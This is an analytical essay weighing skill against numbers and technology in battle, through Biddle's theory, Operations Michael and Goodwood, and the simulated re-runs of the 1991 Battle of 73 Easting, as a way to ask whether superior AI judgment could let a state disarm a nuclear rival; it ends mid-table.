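# Skill against numbers and technology in war, and what it implies for AI and nuclear forces

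## Skill, numbers and technology as explanations of who wins battles

Scholars who study war disagree about why one side wins a battle. Some credit the larger force, some better weapons, and some better use of the troops and weapons available. The answer matters to governments deciding whether to spend money on soldiers, equipment or training. The question is how much the result changes when the same equipment is used better.

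Several writers on artificial intelligence expect that a state with far more capable AI than its rivals could find and destroy their nuclear forces. Whether they are right depends partly on how far good decisions can make up for sensors and weapons the state lacks. Most of the evidence on this comes from conventional war.

### Three families of explanation

The best-known argument that victory depends on how forces are used comes from the American political scientist Stephen Biddle. His *Military Power* (Princeton University Press, 2004) sorts the existing theories of victory into three families. *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (Dupuy Institute, 2016), a summary by the military historian Shawn Woodford, lists them as numerical preponderance, technological superiority and force employment. Force employment is how a military uses its people and equipment, through its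 doctrine, tactics and handling of units. Skill is how well a side does this, whatever the quality of its equipment.

The theory of numerical preponderance predicts that the side with more troops, weapons, population, economic output or military spending will win, and will win by more as its advantage grows. *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, a statistical study of battles by Biddle and Long, attributes this view to realists in international relations, who explain what states do by the balance of power between them. Realists seldom write about battles as such. But if the balance of power decides wars, it presumably does so because the stronger side wins the fighting, and Biddle and Long infer the claim about battles from that.

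Some versions include thresholds: an attacker supposedly needs three times the defender's strength, and a defender about one division for every 25 to 50 kilometres of front. Most people who cite such figures are vague about what they are measuring. Three times as many soldiers differs from three times the "combat power", which already includes some allowance for quality. According to the Dupuy Institute, nobody had found empirical support for the three-to-one rule as of 2016.

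Two kinds of explanation from technology are easily confused. The first, systemic technology theory, deals with weapons that everyone has. It holds that machine guns gave defenders the advantage in the late nineteenth century and that tanks later returned it to attackers. International relations scholars call this offence-defence theory and use it to explain when wars break out, how alliances form and how severe arms races become. Biddle and Long use it to predict that, in warfare since about 1900, attackers should do better the more tanks and ground-attack aircraft there are in a battle, and defenders should do better the more artillery there is. These predictions don't depend on which side has the better tanks.

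Dyadic technology theory holds that a side gains an advantage from a weapon its opponent lacks or has only in a worse version. Better tank armour, for example, helps its owner in both attack and defence. Analysts who compare specific tanks, aircraft and missiles take this approach, and official American combat models include elaborate calculations of the quality of each side's weapons. Lanchester theory, a family of formulas for how two forces wear each other down, is also rooted in this approach.

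If both armies have many tanks and the defender's are better, a systemic theorist leans towards the attacker and a dyadic theorist towards the defender. The claim that technology decides battles therefore doesn't predict a winner unless it specifies which theory is meant. The quality of an army's technology is also hard to measure. Some researchers use military spending per soldier, but Biddle and Long object that this includes much that is unrelated to weapons. Conscripts cost less than professionals, and the United States has to pay to move its forces across oceans and gives its soldiers more comforts in the field than the Soviet Union did.

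Military staffs, historians and scholars of strategy emphasize force employment, weighing tactics, doctrine, experience, morale and leadership largely by informed opinion. International relations theorists mostly ignore it. The people who build combat models tend to hold it constant or leave it out because they believe nobody can measure its effects. Biddle criticized explanations based on force employment too, calling their record of prediction poor.

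In his own theory, Biddle tries to make force employment specific enough to test. The theory centres on what he calls the modern system, the tactics that armies had developed by 1918 for surviving heavy firepower. Its central claim is that how much a new weapon changes a battle depends on how the side facing it fights, so the same technical advance can have opposite effects on two different armies. Richard Kugler's review of *Military Power* (2005) describes Biddle as giving force employment as big a role as the size of the forces and the sophistication of their technology. Biddle does not go so far as to claim that skill can replace numbers and equipment.

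These explanations are hard to test because standard data sets on battles leave out force employment. Biddle and Long instead use factors they think underlie it, such as education, culture and civil-military relations. But "skill" could then become a label for whatever numbers and weapons don't explain, in which case no result could count against it. Better tests keep the equipment the same and change only how it is used, or find historical cases that come close to this.

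### Winning, losing fewer and gaining ground

Which family of explanations looks right also depends on the outcome one picks. Victory, the obvious choice, is hard to score. In the Tet offensive of 1968, the Vietcong failed to start the uprising they wanted and took losses that nearly destroyed them as a fighting force, but the offensive's effect on American politics helped their cause. In 1944 the Germans eventually overran the American defenders of St. Vith, in Belgium, but the defenders had delayed the German advance. Anyone who codes these battles as won or lost has to decide which results mattered, and readers of the data set may never learn what they decided.

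Biddle and Long therefore count losses. The loss-exchange ratio is one side's casualties divided by the other's. Biddle and Long measure enemy losses per friendly loss, so a higher number means a more effective army, but other researchers invert the ratio. Ground gained is another possible measure. Biddle and Long report that using ground instead of losses made no material difference to their results, which suggests that the two are usually correlated, but not always. The Soviet Union won the Winter War of 1939–40 and took Finnish territory while suffering several times the casualties it inflicted.

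Scholars have disputed how far skill and technology explain the result of the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The political scientist Daryl Press argued that the Coalition's skill and its technology were each sufficient for the result, so neither was necessary. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replied that Press had changed the question. People had been surprised by the Coalition's low loss rate, the share of its own force that it lost, he wrote, though few had been surprised that it won or even that it lost far fewer troops than Iraq. Some forecasters had used Israel's 1967 victory as their model, but the Coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's.

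Biddle grants that a difference in skill produced a one-sided win in 1967 without help from new technology, but the winner's loss rate was far higher than in 1991. He argues that an unprecedented outcome needs at least one unprecedented cause. Since armies of very unequal skill had met many times before, he concludes that the new cause in 1991 must have been the way skill combined with new weapons. The premise seems right, but the conclusion does not follow, because new weapons acting alone would also have been unprecedented. Biddle needs other evidence to rule that out. It is still consistent to believe that skill is enough for a lopsided victory but not for a nearly bloodless one.

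Fighting skill is an even less reliable guide to who wins a war than to who wins a battle. In *Transformation* (2006), a largely admiring review of Biddle's book, Owens points out that historians broadly agree that the German army fought more effectively than its opponents in both world wars. Germany lost both because of Allied material superiority and its own bad strategic choices. This does not refute a theory of battles, but it means that evidence about exchange ratios is not enough to show who will win a war.

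### From land battle to nuclear forces

Biddle's theory covers mid- to high-intensity conventional land war, from conflicts like the Arab-Israeli wars to wars between great powers. It does not cover guerrilla or nuclear war, so extending it to an attack on nuclear forces requires a separate argument.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The analyst Nikita Lalwani told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that while two nuclear powers both have it, a first strike by either would be suicidal, and each finds it hard to impose its political preferences on the other. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A disarming strike, or "splendid first strike", is a counterforce attack meant to leave the opponent unable to retaliate to any serious extent. The attacker would have to deal with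 every "leg" of the opposing force at the same time, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists as land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. Land-based missiles sit either in fixed silos or on mobile launchers, which are vehicles that can move and hide between firings. China and Russia have mobile launchers, while the United States, Britain and France do not. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* identifies another obstacle, launch on warning, which is the policy of firing back on sensor data before any warhead has landed. The same article, which the Foundation for American Innovation also published, calls a truly successful strike nearly impossible at present, because an attacker does not know where all the launchers and submarines are and lacks missiles precise and fast enough to destroy them.

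Loss-exchange ratios are almost useless for judging a disarming nuclear strike, where what matters is how many of the enemy's weapons survive. The attacker also can't learn much by trying. A general can change the plan after a failed offensive, but a state whose disarming strike misses part of the target has already started a nuclear war. Destroying nine-tenths of the enemy's force would be an exceptional result in any land battle, but against a nuclear power it could be a catastrophe for the attacker, because one submarine can carry many warheads.

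The best argument for extending Biddle's theory to nuclear forces is that land battles and disarming strikes are both contests between finding and hiding. Concealment and dispersal are central to the modern system, and mobile launcher crews rely on them too. If the analogy holds, though, it helps the defender first. Biddle's theory largely explains how skilled troops survive weapons that ought to kill them, and in a disarming strike the side trying to survive is the one under attack. Evidence on how much skill helps the attacker search has to come from elsewhere, and past hunts for submarines and missile launchers are closer to that problem than infantry assaults are.

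### Better judgment with the same assets

Writers who expect AI to overturn nuclear deterrence usually have several changes in mind at once. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of such views, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as expecting the military advantage from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". The survey itself lists novel weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation among the things that might create such an advantage. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, as described in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, AIs would use sensors to find the enemy's weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them. The *Lawfare* article says it is uncertain whether arsenals would prove so fragile.

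The scenario with billions of drones is weak evidence about what cleverness can do by itself, because a state with that many drones, and the sensors to guide them, might be able to threaten its rivals' launchers even with ordinary officers in charge. The same is largely true of the routes to a first strike in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, which include satellites that detect the wakes of submarines and an ocean full of autonomous sensors. The paper argues that a large technological lead could make a first strike possible, but that success would not be certain enough to justify the risk.

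*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the dangers of a race to build human-level AI, separates two possibilities. Autonomous weapons might knock out command systems and nuclear weapons very quickly, and AI-based intelligence work might make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to locate. The intelligence work could be a gain in judgment, if the AI interprets data from sensors the state already has, or a gain in equipment, if the state builds more sensors.

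Assets are the sensors, platforms and weapons available to a side. Judgment is deciding where to look, what to believe, and what to strike and when, with sensors and weapons held fixed. So software counts as judgment if it picks out a submarine in recordings a navy already makes. A new array of underwater microphones counts as an asset even if an AI designed it, and so does a new cyberweapon.

Suppose a state wants to disarm a nuclear rival but has too few sensors and weapons to do it, even with the best human staff. If an AI with better judgment than any human replaced that staff and nothing else changed, would so few of the rival's weapons survive that the rival could no longer retaliate to any serious extent?

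Let *S*(*J*, *A*) be the number of weapons that survive when the attacker has judgment *J* and assets *A*. The claim that AI can make up for scarce equipment means that *S* comes close to zero when *J* improves and *A* stays fixed. The claim that AI will design and build a better arsenal means that *S* comes close to zero when *A* grows. Both claims could be true, or only the second. Both also assume that the rival's conduct stays fixed, which favors the attacker, since a rival with good AI might also get better at hiding.

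With a given set of assets, an attacker cannot reduce the number of survivors below some minimum, however good its judgment. If it has 100 usable warheads, each able to destroy one launcher, and its rival has 130 launchers parked far apart, at least 30 will survive. Limits on sensors have a similar effect, but it is harder to compute because an attacker can still guess the position of a launcher that no sensor has seen, and some guesses are much better than others. How much an AI's judgment would help depends on how low that minimum is and how close a good human staff already comes to it.

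## How armies survive modern firepower: two offensives, 1918 and 1944

Biddle's theory begins with exposure, meaning how much of an army its enemy can see and hit at a given moment. In the *Introduction* to his book, he writes that by 1914 firepower had made it suicidal for massed troops to move in the open, and that newer weapons have mostly increased the range at which exposed troops can be killed. Armies still have to move to take ground. The modern system, which armies on the Western Front worked out through trial and error, lets them do it with much less exposure.

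### How attackers cross the ground

Attackers first use the terrain to protect themselves. It can provide cover, such as a bank of earth that stops bullets and shell fragments, or concealment, such as standing corn that hides soldiers. Most land that looks flat on a map has enough ditches, hedges and folds to protect a few people at a time from a machine gun. But a long line of soldiers walking forward has to cross whatever is in front of it, so attackers who want protection must take the slow, roundabout routes where the ground provides it.

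A ditch that hides ten soldiers won't hide a hundred, so the attackers also have to disperse. Dispersion protects especially against artillery, because a shell that lands among scattered soldiers hits fewer of them than one that lands in a column. But dispersed soldiers are harder to control. An officer can't shout orders to soldiers spread over half a kilometre, and frightened soldiers out of sight of their officers may stay where they are.

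No headquarters can decide from a map when and where hundreds of groups should each move, so the modern system leaves those decisions to sergeants and lieutenants. Small units that move independently can find the gaps between machine guns, while a rigid line would walk straight into the fire. Soldiers in these units need far more training than soldiers who only have to keep in step, and their superiors have to give up some authority.

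Attackers eventually run out of cover. They cross the open stretches with the help of suppressive fire, which is meant to keep the defenders' heads down whether or not it hits anyone. A machine gunner crouching at the bottom of a trench can't aim. Suppression uses a great deal of ammunition, keeps part of the force from advancing, and depends on timing. If the shelling stops a few minutes early, the defenders are back at their guns before the infantry arrives.

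Combined arms means using infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft together so that each deals with a weapon that would stop another. Machine-gun bullets bounce off a tank, but its crew sees badly, and a hidden anti-tank gun can destroy it from a long way off. Infantry can find that gun and kill its crew, and artillery can suppress it if it is in range and somebody near the front can report its position. The arms have to practise together for this to work, and a force that stays together moves at the pace of its slowest part.

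### How defenders absorb an attack

An attacker chooses where to attack, so even an army no larger than its enemy can thin out most of its line and mass troops and guns against one stretch. Biddle calls this differential concentration. A defender who puts everything in the front trench will have most of it in the wrong place and the rest under a bombardment that the attacker has planned in detail.

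Depth helps defenders survive the bombardment. The defender holds the front thinly and puts most troops and guns in concealed positions for several kilometres behind it, where the attacker's gunners can't see them and may not reach them. Attackers who get through the first positions then face fresh ones, and by then the attackers' own artillery is far behind. The defender loses ground and many of the soldiers who hold the forward posts.

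Reserves are units that a commander keeps out of the fight until it is clear where the main attack has fallen, and depth gives them time to get there. In a passage from *Understanding War* (1987) reprinted by the Dupuy Institute, the military historian Trevor Dupuy argued that a defence without reserves is "disastrously vulnerable", because an attacker with the initiative can make much of the firepower in a defensive line useless. He was answering officers who object that an outnumbered army can't leave firepower idle.

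Finally, defenders counterattack while the attackers are tired, scattered and short of artillery support, which takes speed and practice. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the German army of 1918 drilled its soldiers to fall back to the second line under heavy shelling, strike back quickly, and reorganize as soon as they had driven off an attack, because more shells would follow.

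In *Military Power*, Biddle argues that politics keeps many states from fighting this way. A government that defends in depth gives up territory where its citizens live. Reserves strong enough to counterattack can look to the neighbours like an invasion force. Dictators have reason to fear junior officers who act without orders, and class or ethnic divisions can keep senior officers from trusting their subordinates. Short-service conscripts leave before they have learned much, and defence bureaucracies often prefer buying equipment to paying for exercises. If Biddle is right, a government can't simply decide to have a skilled army. He does not offer a full theory of which states will overcome these obstacles.

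### Why numbers need survivors

Suppose an attacker sends *N* soldiers across ground that the defender can sweep with fire, and a fraction *s* of them get across, so *sN* arrive to fight. If 3,000 soldiers advance upright in lines and 5 per cent get across, 150 reach the enemy's trench. If 1,000 use cover and suppressive fire and half get across, 500 reach it. These figures are invented, but tactics could plausibly change *s* by a factor of ten, and few attackers outnumber their enemies by ten to one.

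This reasoning underlies Biddle's claim that superior numbers can be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on how the two sides fight. It holds best for weapons such as artillery that hit a roughly constant share of whoever is in the area. Numbers help more directly against a few guns that must aim at one target at a time, because the gunners may run out of time before they run out of targets. When *s* is high, the larger force also has more people left to exploit a success.

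### Operation Michael, March 1918

Biddle tested the theory on battles that should have gone the other way if numbers or technology were decisive. In Operation Michael the German army attacked the British on the Western Front, where for three years attackers had suffered enormous casualties and gained little ground. Russia's collapse had freed 48 German divisions to move west. *German Spring Offensives 1918* (Watson, 2016) puts the resulting balance at 191 German divisions to 178 Allied ones, a 7 per cent advantage. The Germans had few tanks, but they had 6,473 guns and 3,532 mortars for the attack. General Erich Ludendorff, who in effect commanded the German army, also brought in squadrons from the Eastern Front to bomb and strafe (Phifer, 2021).

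Ludendorff gave his assault divisions the best equipment and the fittest men, and they trained for four weeks in infiltration, slipping past strongpoints and leaving them for the troops behind. Before the assault, German guns fired for five hours at the British batteries, supply lines and communications as well as the front trenches. The infantry then advanced behind a creeping barrage, shellfire that moved forward ahead of them.

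New British doctrine also called for a deep defence, with the front divided into three zones (Roads to the Great War, a history blog, 2023). But Fifth Army, which took the worst of the attack, was short of men to hold the zones. *The Western Front, 1918* (Beckett, Bowman and Connelly, 2017) describes a British force already under considerable strain after the battles of 1917. The British had also spent two years learning to attack and much less time learning to defend. Biddle finds that their actual positions were shallow.

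The Germans overran 255 square kilometres on the first day, by Watson's figures, and 3,100 by the time the offensive ended on 5 April, and took 90,000 prisoners. According to the Tank Museum's *Operation Michael*, they took more ground in sixteen days than the Allies had in the whole war. Casualties were much more even. The museum gives about 254,000 for the Allies and 240,000 for the Germans, or 1.06 Allied casualties for each German one. Without the prisoners, the Allied figure falls to about 165,000. Judged by losses alone, Michael was a draw at best for the Germans, and Biddle's case rests mostly on the ground they took.

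The overall balance also hides local differences in strength. According to Weapons and Warfare, Fifth Army had 12 divisions on about 68 kilometres of front and faced 43 German ones, while the neighbouring Third Army had 14 on about 45 kilometres and faced 19. Across the sector the Germans had 2,508 heavy guns to the British 976. Numbers could therefore explain why the Germans broke through against Fifth Army, where they had more than three times as many divisions. They gained much less on 28 March, when they attacked Third Army near Arras and failed within two days. The Tank Museum points out that the defences there were stronger than Fifth Army's had been, and that there was no fog to hide the German infantry as there had been on the first day.

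Biddle can fairly reply that concentration is part of the modern system. With nearly equal totals, Ludendorff could outnumber Fifth Army so heavily only by accepting weakness elsewhere and keeping his preparations secret. But then skill worked by creating a local advantage in numbers, so Michael isn't evidence that skill beats numbers. The better evidence for German tactics is that attackers had been massing troops and guns on chosen stretches of the Western Front since 1915 without breaking through like this. Fog also helped the Germans, but we can't tell how much from a single morning.

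Biddle describes Michael as a breakthrough that the Germans failed to exploit. Their infantry outran its artillery and lost the suppressive fire the method depended on. The British fought from old trenches and shell holes on the 1916 Somme battlefield, and Roads to the Great War notes that the Allies could bring up reserves by rail much faster than the Germans could walk. Ludendorff made this worse with poor decisions that his battalions' skill did not make up for. He set no final territorial objective, overlooked the railway hubs whose capture could have driven the British from the continent, and sent his armies in several directions. Paier, in *The German Offensives, 1918*, mostly credits infiltration tactics for the early success and blames the failure on the broken terrain and the lack of a final objective.

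Germany also could not replace its skilled soldiers. Even before the attack, it had too few experienced officers to lead its companies. By the summer, Watson writes, Germany had suffered nearly a million casualties in its offensives, the front was 120 kilometres longer, and the fittest and best-trained soldiers had died in disproportionate numbers. The Americans, with a million soldiers in France by July, could cover Allied losses. This does not undo the gains of March, which Biddle set out to explain, but it suggests that an army relying on a skilled minority uses up some of its advantage each time it attacks.

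### Operation Goodwood, July 1944

Biddle's second case is a British failure. Six weeks after the Normandy landings, the British tried to drive three armoured divisions south from near Caen, with infantry and Canadian troops attacking on either side. *Breakthroughs* (Posen, Heginbotham and colleagues, 2009), a set of case studies of the armoured battles of 1944, gives the force estimates below. Assault guns are armoured vehicles much like tanks but usually without a turret.

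| | British and Canadian | German | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 160,000 | 70,000 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Tanks and assault guns | 1,300 | 380 | 3.4 to 1 |
| Anti-tank guns | 1,214 | 148 | 8.2 to 1 |
| Field guns | 720 | 197 | 3.7 to 1 |
| Aircraft, first day | 4,500 | about 100 | 45 to 1 |
| Shells fired, first day | 80,000 | 4,500 | 18 to 1 |

On the morning of 18 July bombers dropped 7,000 tons of bombs on the German front. They knocked out 53 of the 110 tanks and assault guns in the bombed area and left many of the survivors helpless for about two hours. The leading British tanks drove some eight kilometres almost unopposed. But the bombs had hit only the front of the defence, and those 53 vehicles were about a seventh of the German total.

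The Germans had arranged their forces in five layers, about twelve kilometres deep. Infantry held the nearest villages, with tanks and assault guns behind them. Farther back, 78 high-velocity anti-aircraft guns, also excellent against tanks, stood mostly along a low ridge. An armoured division waited in reserve, and another armoured group waited behind all five layers. British intelligence expected only artillery past a railway line about eight kilometres from the start, and the planners had aimed few bombs at the ridge and none behind it.

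Most of this arrangement was a day old. On the night of 16 July a German aircraft dropped flares over the river crossings and photographed the British build-up. The next day Field Marshal Erwin Rommel and the local corps commander, Sepp Dietrich, decided where to put the troops they had. This is close to an example of better judgment with the same assets, although a fresh infantry division arriving from southern France made it easier, and the photographs gave the two commanders more information.

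The British, meanwhile, had to attack from a bridgehead of nine square kilometres, through three lanes in their own minefield, each one tank wide. For the first six kilometres only one armoured brigade could deploy at a time. The leading division's commander, Major General "Pip" Roberts, had to send his infantry brigade to clear two villages while his tanks went on. The tanks also left their artillery behind, across the river Orne. Only one controller had a radio that could reach the fighter-bombers overhead, and the Germans destroyed his vehicle within two hours. Late in the morning the tanks attacked the ridge almost alone. Roberts's division lost 126 tanks that day, about half its total.

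The British advanced about ten kilometres in three days, though their orders had listed Falaise, 35 kilometres from Caen, as an objective. They lost 400 tanks and about 5,000 men. The Germans lost about 110 tanks, some 50 of them to the bombers, along with 2,500 prisoners and perhaps 1,500 other casualties. Posen and colleagues exclude losses from the bombing and find that the British lost more than six tanks for each German tank and roughly 2.5 soldiers for each German soldier. Including the bombing lowers the ratio for soldiers to about 1.25. About two-thirds of the tanks counted as lost on each side could be repaired.

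On 19 July the British used infantry, tanks and artillery together, and Roberts's division took both its objectives and captured a German battalion almost whole. The British army, its equipment and most of the German guns were the same as the day before. The 19 July result therefore supports Biddle better than the overall result does, although the British had stopped hoping for a rapid advance. Combining arms did not guarantee success. The next day a Canadian infantry division, supported by tanks, attacked the western part of the ridge against fresh armoured troops, and the attackers lost 1,500 men and 56 tanks.

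Posen and colleagues put more weight on space than Biddle does. The Germans had about 1.5 battalions for each kilometre of front, which was dense for Normandy. On the first day the British got 46 battalions into action while 29 more waited behind them, and one of their three armoured divisions got only a single battalion into action. Posen and colleagues argue that better cooperation between tanks and infantry would have reduced British losses somewhat, but that only a very different plan would have changed the result. Extra troops can evidently be useless because they have no room to fight, as well as because too few survive. This is compatible with theories that emphasise numbers, since some of them also include how densely a defender fills the front. Biddle can answer that choosing to attack from a tiny bridgehead, in view of the enemy, was bad force employment.

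The Germans also had better tanks and anti-tank guns, so a theory based on weapon quality does not clearly predict a British victory. Biddle rejects German tank quality as the explanation. The fighting of 19 July partly supports him, because the same German weapons did less damage when the British used infantry and artillery against them. Biddle also rejects the idea that General Bernard Montgomery only meant to keep German armour away from the Americans. Posen and colleagues agree that Montgomery wanted a breakthrough, despite last-minute doubts. If he did not, the ten kilometres matter less, but the loss of 400 tanks still needs explaining.

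### Hard cases and hindsight

Owens thinks Biddle's argument is stronger because the cases seemed to suit the rival theories. A single battle can be strong evidence against those theories if they firmly predicted the wrong result. But the predictions were less firm than they seem, because a numbers theorist who knew the local balance could have predicted the outcome of Michael, and one who knew how densely the Germans held their front could have doubted that Goodwood would succeed.

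The choice of battles matters as well. On 25 July, five days after Goodwood ended, the Americans attacked further west in Operation Cobra. They too began with a massive bombardment, put six divisions against a front of 6.5 kilometres, and broke through the next day. The Germans had kept seven of their nine armoured divisions opposite the British. Material superiority seems to have worked in Cobra, though Posen and colleagues add that the German commander made several bad mistakes, so Biddle can also cite the battle as evidence for his argument.

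Hindsight can bias judgments of skill, since a historian who knows that the tanks burned can easily conclude that their commanders misused them. Some of Biddle's evidence avoids this problem because anyone could have measured the depth of a defence and the share of it in reserve before the fighting began. At Goodwood the Germans kept about 8 of their 29 battalions, adjusted for losses, out of the first day's fighting. Other evidence also predates the outcome, since the German assault divisions did their special training before Michael, and before his tanks set off at Goodwood, Roberts had already objected to being separated from his infantry.

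It is harder to say which mistake mattered. Many accounts blame Goodwood's failure on a shortage of infantry to clear the villages, but Weapons and Warfare argues that Roberts's armoured brigade had enough infantry and would have taken the village of Cagny if he had allowed a planned attack. Posen and colleagues wanted a battle in which an attacker with superior resources also did most things right against a competent enemy, but found none among their five. These cases therefore can't show how much of the British failure better tactics would have prevented.

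## The Battle of 73 Easting, fought once and then re-run by computer

Michael and Goodwood were each fought only once, but American analysts re-ran a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War on a computer, changing one thing at a time.

### The deaths that nobody forecast

In less than six weeks, the Coalition's 795,000 troops defeated the Iraqi army with 240 killed, fewer than one soldier in 3,000. According to *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996), that loss rate was less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland and France in 1939–40, and about a thousandth of the US Marines' on the Pacific island of Tarawa in 1943.

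Few people had expected this. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts*, in September 1990 the press reported an official American estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded. That December, military medical staff reportedly told the defence secretary to expect 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 killed. In mid-February, Army personnel planners still expected 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat.

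Outside analysts were closer. Barry Posen worked from Allied losses in Normandy and Israeli losses in 1967 and 1973, and forecast 4,000 to 10,000 casualties, including about 1,000 dead at the low end. Joshua Epstein used a combat model and forecast 1,049 to 4,136 American dead. John Mearsheimer predicted fewer than 1,000. In fact 148 Americans died. Biddle calculates that the best published forecast was three times too high, and that most were more than ten times too high.

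Mearsheimer had compared the quality of the two armies by judgment, without a combat model. His "fewer than 1,000" was a loose upper bound, and one good forecast is weak evidence for a method. Still, the models had evidently left out something important.

### Forty minutes in a sandstorm

Iraq had placed 26 divisions of conscript infantry along the Saudi border, nine better mechanised divisions behind them, and the eight divisions of its elite Republican Guard farther back. After more than five weeks of bombing, the Coalition attacked on the ground on 24 February. Two corps that had secretly moved west swung around the end of the border defences, where the conscripts surrendered in large numbers. Iraq then moved about six Guard and Army divisions across the Coalition's path to protect its retreat.

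The US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was scouting ahead of the main force on 26 February when it ran into a brigade of the Guard's Tawakalna Division. The battle is named after a north–south map line, 73 Easting, because the desert there has no towns. Three American troops, each about the size of a company, fought in it. *73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle, 1992) lists their vehicles as 28 M1A1 tanks and 37 Bradleys, which are thinly armoured and carry a light cannon and anti-tank missiles. The Iraqis had 91 tanks and infantry fighting vehicles.

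Captain H.R. McMaster's troop made contact at about 4 p.m., in a sandstorm, and attacked at once. In some 40 minutes its nine tanks and twelve Bradleys hit 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. After dark the Iraqis counterattacked in several waves, which the Americans beat back. In all, the three troops destroyed 113 armoured vehicles, a total that apparently includes anti-aircraft and command vehicles as well as the 91. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one of its crew. American fire destroyed another vehicle by mistake.

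Other units of the same corps had similar results over the next two days, which makes it less likely that 73 Easting was a fluke. At Medina Ridge an American brigade destroyed a Guard brigade of about its own size and had no casualties. In the Wadi al-Batin a battalion destroyed more than 160 armoured vehicles and lost fewer than six. The corps as a whole destroyed up to 1,350 tanks and lost at most 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

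### Did the Iraqis fight?

The simplest explanation of Iraq's defeat is that most of its army barely fought. Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, argues that morale and leadership were so bad that most soldiers were only going through the motions. The remnants of one Iraqi company surrendered to a newspaper reporter. Mueller also thinks the army was far smaller than American commanders said. They estimated 545,000 troops at the start of the war, but an Air Force survey gave an upper limit of 336,000, and a congressional report estimated that 183,000 were left when the ground attack began. Many soldiers had gone home on leave and never come back.

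Biddle accepts much of this for the conscripts on the border, but the Republican Guard behaved differently. Bullets struck American vehicles at 73 Easting, so Iraqi infantry were still shooting as tanks passed within a few hundred metres. Some hid until the Americans had driven past and then fired rockets at them from behind. The Iraqi crews had moved their vehicles to the position two days earlier, so they hadn't deserted. An Iraqi battalion within earshot of the battle could have left or surrendered during a lull of several hours, but it stayed, fought after midnight and was wiped out.

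Biddle counts at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles in the Iraqi divisions known to have resisted. If they had done as much damage per vehicle as the losing Arab armies did in 1967, the Coalition would have lost about 160 armoured vehicles. It lost about 40, so the Iraqis who fought did about a quarter as much damage per vehicle as the Arab armies, or less if more than 1,200 vehicles resisted. That makes the Coalition's low losses less puzzling than its death rate suggests. The death rate was so low partly because many of the Coalition's 795,000 troops never met a resisting Iraqi, in part because bombing had already destroyed about half of Iraq's tanks.

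Better tanks don't fully explain the result either. The Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army did, though they attacked mostly in M60s, a 1960s tank without thermal sights, which detect heat and so work at night and through dust. At the Army's National Training Center in California, American units with M1A1s regularly lose mock battles to a resident force that plays the enemy with simulated Soviet equipment. That force fights on the same ground all year, so home advantage probably accounts for some of its wins.

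Besides Israel's victory in 1967, Biddle cites other British victories as evidence that a gap in skill was not enough to explain the Coalition's low losses. The British fought poorly prepared Italians in North Africa in 1941, and the Royal Marines fought Argentine conscripts in 1982. The winners' loss rates in those campaigns were at least ten times the Coalition's.

### Sand piles and empty tanks

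The Iraqi mistakes were often elementary. Western crews dig their tanks into the ground and hide the soil, but the Guard left its vehicles on the surface and pushed sand up around them. On flat desert the piles marked each position from thousands of metres away. They gave no protection either, and American crews saw their rounds go through the sand and the vehicle behind it and keep going. The Guard also laid almost no mines and dug no ditches to slow an attacker, though it had held some of these positions for days.

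The main Iraqi force also did not know that the Americans were coming. One captured lieutenant told his interrogators that he first learned of the attack when the turret of the tank beside him blew off. The force had posted a few observers in front, but the Americans evidently destroyed them before they could report. An army can guard against that by treating a missed radio check as a sign that the post has been attacked. The Iraqis either had no such rule or ignored it.

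Weeks of bombing had made this much worse. Iraqi crews had learned that aircraft targeted vehicles, so they slept and sheltered away from them. When the first shells landed at 73 Easting, many took them for another air raid and ran to their bunkers. By the time they realized it was a ground attack and ran back, the Americans had destroyed dozens of vehicles. In one sector, no Iraqi was seen to fire back for 18 minutes. Coalition aircraft had helped the ground troops by driving crews out of tanks that the bombing hadn't hit.

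Iraqi artillery gave almost no help. Biddle attributes this to poor coordination, and the gunners did fail to hit even fixed points as the Americans drove past them. But the air campaign had destroyed nearly 60 per cent of Iraq's artillery in the theatre, so a shortage of guns may explain some of the apparent incompetence.

The Americans, by contrast, made few mistakes. They kept a tight formation through a long drive in a sandstorm, and 182 of their 215 shots hit. The Strategy Bridge's *Eagle Troop at the Battle of 73 Easting* opens with a passage from the journalist Rick Atkinson, who credits American weapons, doctrine and soldiers together. Most people who have studied the battle would agree, but they disagree about whether the effects of the three simply added up or whether each made the others more effective.

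### Fighting it again in Janus

Janus is an Army combat simulation in which every tank, fighting vehicle and infantry team is a separate object on a digital map. Survey teams had measured where each destroyed Iraqi vehicle stood, and interviewers had questioned the American crews about the battle. Christenson and Zirkle, analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, entered those positions and the path of every American vehicle into Janus by hand.

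In each run, the program moves the American vehicles along their paths and keeps checking which vehicles can see which. A crew that sees a target in range fires. Random draws then determine whether the round hits and whether the hit kills, using tables of probabilities for each weapon against each target. Results vary, so analysts average several runs. To imitate the sandstorm, Christenson and Zirkle limited ordinary optical sights to 400 metres but left thermal sights, which only the Americans had, with a much longer range.

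Biddle, who worked at the same institute, compared eight versions of the battle. His base case used the real weapons and movements and included two Iraqi mistakes, the sand piles and the lack of warning. In it, the Americans lost an average of 2 of their 68 vehicles, counting three that carried artillery observers. In the real battle, they lost 1 to Iraqi fire. He then corrected the mistakes, took away American technology, or made the Americans clumsier.

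| Iraqi vehicles | Warning of the attack | US thermal sights | Coalition air supremacy | US formation | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
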